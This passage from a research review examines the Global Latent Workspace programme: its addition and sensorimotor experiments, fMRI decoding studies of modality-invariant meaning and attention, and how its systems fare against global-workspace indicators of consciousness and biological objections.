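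The system has an input module, an increment module that adds one, and an output module. A small recurrent network, the router, sets how far the gate between each module and the workspace opens at each step. To add 3 to 5, the router should let the 5 in, call the increment module three times and then send the 8 to the output. The system receives the 5 only at the first step, so the workspace has to hold the running total.

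In the simpler version, the researchers designed the modules by hand and trained only the router. It learned the right sequence and got all 90 combinations correct. The harder version reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, through a workspace trained with the group's usual four losses. Its increment module learned to add one while the researchers supplied the correct sequence of gates. The router then learned the sequence, and the system reached 90.0% accuracy on new images. The system often kept counting after giving its answer.

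A system that has learned a procedure should be able to apply it to numbers it has not practised with. To test this, the researchers left some values of the number to be added out of training. In one test, the systems trained on adding numbers from 1 to 7 and then had to add 9. The researchers compared the hand-designed workspace system with a small transformer and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. The workspace system did significantly better in every condition except the one where the systems trained on 1 to 7 and had to add 8.

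Its internal behaviour also looked like counting, because the time it took to reach a confident answer rose in proportion to the number it had to add. The other two networks reached an answer almost immediately, as if from memory.

The comparison favours the workspace system, though, because the researchers had given it a perfect "add one" operation. It only had to learn how many times to apply that operation, while the LSTM and transformer had to learn addition from examples. The study shows that a router can learn to reuse a known operation and sometimes extend the pattern, but it does not show that the system can discover the operations a problem needs.

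The router receives the number to be added but not the contents of the workspace, so it also cannot check the running total or change course after a mistake. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest opening the gates based on the contents of the workspace and modules, as the roadmap proposed. The 2026 attention mechanism uses the workspace's contents, but it chooses among inputs presented together and has not yet been used over a series of steps.

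### From simulated agents to robots

According to the roadmap, the workspace should also connect what an agent sees with what it can do. Kuske and VanRullen (2025) tested this in *Sensorimotor Affordances in a Global Latent Workspace*, using Obstacle Tower, a 3D video game with jumping and puzzles. They trained an agent to play, recorded 850,000 pairs of images and actions, and used the pairs to train a workspace linking vision to movement.

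Given an image, the workspace produced a movement that matched the agent's in 74% of cases. It grouped images by their associated actions more clearly than the vision module did, especially for jumping and moving forwards or sideways. It could also turn movements into scenes. Forward movement tended to produce open space, and backward movement produced walls.

The 74% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often always guessing the most common movement would be right. It also reflects only what the agent did, although a scene may offer several affordances. Kuske and VanRullen note that their system is not yet a fully integrated agent, because the workspace learned from the recordings and did not control the game.

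The group does not appear to have published results from a physical robot. When ANITI (2024) advertised a doctoral post in the C3-PO project, it asked for experience with control software on real robots, so such experiments are at least part of the plan. They would be a harder test of GW-Dreamer's savings, because a robot cannot easily collect randomly sampled scenes or obtain an exact list of the attributes around it.

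### Reasoning without a workspace

In 2021, the hope was that a workspace could support System 2 reasoning, but this approach now has competitors. By late 2026, general-purpose AI models not built on the GLW architecture could solve long mathematical problems. The group's own demonstration of step-by-step reasoning is still limited to single-digit addition.

Other systems can manage without this architecture, partly because they can store intermediate results in writing, as Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen point out. Maxwell Nye and colleagues found in 2021 that language models add more accurately when they can write these results on a "scratchpad". The text stores each result for the next step, much as the workspace stores the running total. Other researchers have had language models pass latent vectors from step to step instead of words. The transformer in the addition study had no scratchpad,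 so its failures are weak evidence about models that reason in writing.

At least some kinds of long reasoning therefore do not require a GLW. A GLW could still make such reasoning more efficient or more reliable, but the group has not tested one against a general-purpose model on the same problem.

The success of large models does less to undermine the programme's claims about frugality and robustness. ANITI says C3-PO aims to build "frugal" models of perception and cognition for robots, and a model that solves harder problems with far more resources does not refute that aim. Small-scale experiments support it. Systems with a workspace needed fewer matched examples, fewer real steps once the workspace had been trained, and fewer retrained parameters when inputs became unreliable. The experiments also show that a workspace can keep working when an input is missing or noisy, but they compare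 it with small networks, not with the large models that a robot's designer could now use instead.

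## What do the models say about the brain and about consciousness?

According to CORDIS, VanRullen's ERC project aims to build GLW models of growing complexity, "evaluate their correspondence with brain networks" and so test GWT explicitly. The group has since built models and scanned people's brains, but it does not appear to have published a direct comparison of the two. The progress report on CORDIS mentions none, and no title in the project's publication list there suggests one.

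### Predictions about the brain

VanRullen and Kanai describe what neuroscientists should find if the brain has a workspace like theirs. Their most specific prediction concerns the internal copies, which connect the workspace to each module. A visual internal copy would be a group of neurons that responds mainly to sights but also depends heavily on meaning. These neurons could become active when someone hears the word "tiger" with no tiger in view, but only when the whole workspace ignites. They suggest looking for internal copies in frontal regions, where researchers have often recorded sensory and multimodal responses.

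They also expect these neurons to oscillate. Cycle-consistency could work in the brain as a form of predictive coding, in which groups of neurons predict each other's activity and reduce the errors. Such loops can produce rhythmic activity, so internal copies might have a characteristic frequency. The paper doesn't specify one, which makes the prediction harder to refute.

Other suggestions reinterpret known phenomena. General anaesthesia impairs long-range connections in the brain, which could stop translation between modules. Synaesthesia, in which a sound might evoke a colour, could be translation working too strongly.

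The Toulouse experiments use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow and can show where the brain holds information. Detecting ignition or oscillations requires measurements a fraction of a second apart, but the group's scanner took two seconds per scan.

### One decoder for pictures and captions

In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) scanned six people while each viewed more than 8,000 photographs or short captions, one at a time. The participants pressed a button when an item matched the one before it, including when a caption described the previous photograph.

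The researchers then trained decoders, simple linear models that convert a pattern of brain activity into the feature vector that an AI model produces for the same scene. They scored each decoder by checking whether its vector was closer to the right scene's vector than to a wrong one's, so guessing would give 50%. Decoders trained on responses to both photographs and captions averaged 81.9%, compared with 78.2% for those trained only on photographs and 72.5% for those trained only on captions.

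The joint decoder matched the photograph decoder on photographs and beat the caption decoder on captions. Brain responses to pictures therefore help decode responses to sentences, which suggests that the two share some structure. The joint decoder also had more training data, and the researchers attribute its high accuracy to this.

To find where the shared information lies, they repeated the analysis on one small patch of cortex at a time. A patch counted only if the joint decoder worked on both kinds of input and decoders trained on one kind also worked on the other. Large areas of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes met both criteria, mostly in the left hemisphere. The strongest results came from the area where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet.

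Participants also imagined scenes they had memorised from captions. The joint decoder scored 72.5% on these without any training on imagined scenes, slightly better than the single-modality decoders. This fits part of the internal-copy prediction, since the brain represented a scene that was not in view, but it does not test the other part, that such activity comes with ignition.

The experiment shows shared meaning across modalities, but it does not show a workspace. Nikolaus and colleagues call the regions good candidates for a workspace, but say they could instead belong to modules that receive the broadcast. The results also fit theories without a GWT-style workspace, such as the idea that "convergence zones" across the cortex gradually merge information from the senses. The matching task may have made the sharing look more widespread than it usually is, because it gave people a reason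 to picture the captions and silently describe the photographs.

The feature vectors came from existing AI models, not from a GLW. Vectors from GPT-2, a text-only language model, worked almost as well (85.3%) as those from ImageBind, the best multimodal model (85.7%), so successful decoding is weak evidence about the brain's architecture. A direct test could check whether workspace vectors match activity in the candidate regions better than vectors from the group's CLIP-like baseline do.

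### Does shared meaning need attention?

According to GWT, information needs attention to enter the workspace. In *Attention increases the spread of modality-invariant information across the cortex*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) therefore scanned five of the participants again, telling them to attend only to the photographs in half of the runs and only to the captions in the other half. They reused the decoders from the first experiment without further training.

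A decoder trained on the other modality was about eight percentage points less accurate when people ignored an item than when they attended to it. It still did better than chance for ignored items, but the shared information was largely confined to a small area where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet. When people attended to the item, the shared information was present across much of the temporal, parietal and frontal cortex, in almost the same regions as before.

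GWT would predict the wide spread if attention admits an item and broadcast then carries it around the brain. The small area is harder for GWT to explain, because Baars's version implies that the brain extracts shared meaning only from attended items. Participants may have attended to some items they were supposed to ignore. The researchers also suggest that the brain processes single words automatically, as in the Stroop task, where the meaning of a colour word interferes with naming the colour of its letters.

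The study still cannot distinguish a workspace from the modules that receive its broadcasts, because an ignored item should be missing from both. It also varied only which modality people attended to. The researchers suggest making items of the same modality compete, which would be closer to the competition in GWT.

### Access and experience

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, such as the feeling of pain. VanRullen and Kanai think access consciousness fits their architecture more naturally, because the expected benefits of a GLW come from making information available and do not depend on subjective experience. Some researchers take the same view of GWT in general, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), while the theory's supporters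 reply that global availability is central to what people mean by conscious experience.

VanRullen and Kanai do not rule out phenomenal consciousness, and identify two features that might contribute to it. Grounding could explain why people can sense, without reaching for a cup, how they might grasp it. The two-way connection between the workspace and a sensory module could explain why experience is vivid, since the workspace can draw on sensory detail and add meaning to it.

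They regard whether a GLW would have experiences as an empirical question, but say that nobody can answer it without first choosing a measure of consciousness, such as integrated information. Different measures could give different answers for the same network, and the paper doesn't choose one, which makes the position hard to refute.

VanRullen and Kanai also acknowledge that a GLW may lack self-monitoring, which Dehaene and colleagues consider a separate part of human and animal consciousness. The 2026 attention mechanism is arguably a small step towards self-monitoring because it gives unreliable inputs less weight, but it does not give the system an estimate of its own confidence.

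The group's later experimental work is more cautious. Maytié and colleagues built GW-Dreamer "without committing to (or rejecting)" the theory's assumptions about consciousness.

### Checking the systems against a list

Butlin, Long and 17 colleagues, including VanRullen and Kanai, took a more systematic approach in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They derived 14 "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness and argued that a system with more of them is a better candidate for being conscious. They preferred this to behavioural tests because AI systems can learn to imitate people while working quite differently inside. Their working assumption was computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

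VanRullen also co-wrote the follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), which defends using such indicators to judge how likely a particular system is to be conscious.

Four of the indicators come from GWT, which Butlin and colleagues treat as a theory of phenomenal consciousness for this purpose. In 2023 they judged that the Toulouse roadmap included the important features but was not a working system. The Toulouse group has since built systems that can be compared with each indicator.

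**Parallel modules.** The systems meet this condition most easily. Their image and text networks learn separately and can process inputs independently, although most systems have only two or three modules.

**Limited capacity with selection.** GW-Dreamer's workspace is small enough to count as limited, but it gives its inputs fixed, equal weights, so it doesn't select among them. The attention mechanism of Bertin-Johannet and colleagues does select among inputs, but only by blending them, and even a badly corrupted input keeps some weight. Butlin and colleagues point out that graded weighting of this kind has no equivalent of all-or-none ignition, though the indicator doesn't require one.

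**Global broadcast.** The group's decoders translate the workspace's content into every module's format, which meets the indicator as worded. But Butlin and colleagues add that information must flow back to the input modules and influence their processing. Although a decoded vector can make the vision module draw a picture in the group's systems, it does not change how that frozen module encodes the next picture, so broadcast is incomplete on this stricter reading. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) notes that some definitions require the workspace to interact with only some modules, while VanRullen and Kanai's requires broadcast to all of them.

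Attention must select information according to the system's current state, and the workspace must be able to use one module after another to complete a complex task. The 2026 attention mechanism selects by state and the addition system works in sequence, but none of the group's published systems appears to do both.

The group has therefore built most of the pieces, but no single system that clearly has all four properties. Such a system would be a strong candidate for consciousness only if both GWT and computational functionalism were right.

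Rival designs lack different parts of a global workspace. DeepMind's Perceiver collects many kinds of input in one small latent space, and Arthur Juliani and colleagues argued in 2022 that it already has a working global workspace. Butlin and colleagues disagree, mainly because it lacks broadcast. Only one of its output modules acts on the workspace's contents at a time, and its input modules generally receive nothing back.

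Anirudh Goyal and colleagues (2022) built a shared workspace in which modules compete to write and all of them can read the result. They trained the modules together, so these learned a common format and needed no translators. Unlike a GLW, such a system cannot simply add pretrained networks. Butlin and colleagues question whether Goyal's modules were specialised, since each handled a part of the same image or sequence. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes the Global Key-Value Workspace, a 2026 design that adds an explicit workspace to pretrained language models.

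### Challenges from brain tests and biology

In 2025 a group of laboratories called Cogitate published a large test of the neuronal workspace theory and a competitor, integrated information theory (IIT). IIT identifies consciousness with how a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiments, and the researchers registered their plans in advance (Templeton World Charity Foundation, *COGITATE*, 2025). The researchers used three methods to record brain activity while 256 people looked at clearly visible images.

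The neuronal workspace theory predicted ignition when an image appeared and again when it disappeared, because the contents of consciousness change both times. The researchers generally did not find the second ignition. They also found that the prefrontal cortex carried information about only some features of the images. The results also challenged IIT, because the sustained synchronisation it predicted at the back of the brain was missing.

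Oscar Ferrante, a member of Cogitate, said on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025) that the aim was not to change the theorists' minds and that "one project is not enough" to do so. The results are also more relevant to the theory's claims about where and when ignition happens than to the general idea of a workspace. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness*, some defenders of GWT argue that no single brain region contains the workspace.

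These results are a problem for the GLW as a model of the brain. VanRullen and Kanai expect internal copies to become active together with global ignition, and this prediction is harder to test if the contents of consciousness can change without a visible ignition. The results do not affect the GLW's engineering benefits, which do not depend on how the prefrontal cortex works.

A different objection is that no computer program could be conscious, whatever its architecture. Anil Seth, Ned Block and IIT's developer, Giulio Tononi, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. According to Fleming's *Unconscious by default?* (2026), they distinguish intelligence from consciousness, challenge computational functionalism and appeal to theories on which consciousness depends on what a system is made of. One such theory is biological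 naturalism, which *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines as the view that consciousness requires a living substrate.

Steve Fleming, a neuroscientist who co-signed the 2023 list of indicators, criticises the distinction between intelligence and consciousness. He argues that Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that it includes any ability researchers can measure in an AI system, so no experiment could provide evidence of consciousness. Yet research on human consciousness has advanced by studying functions such as global availability, which a GLW is designed to provide.

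Fleming also argues that whether such functions need biology is an empirical question, and that engineers might one day reproduce any biological process that proves essential. This is a good reply to people who rule out AI consciousness by definition, but the post does not answer the other two arguments in detail. If consciousness requires living tissue, a GLW with all four workspace indicators would still have no experiences.
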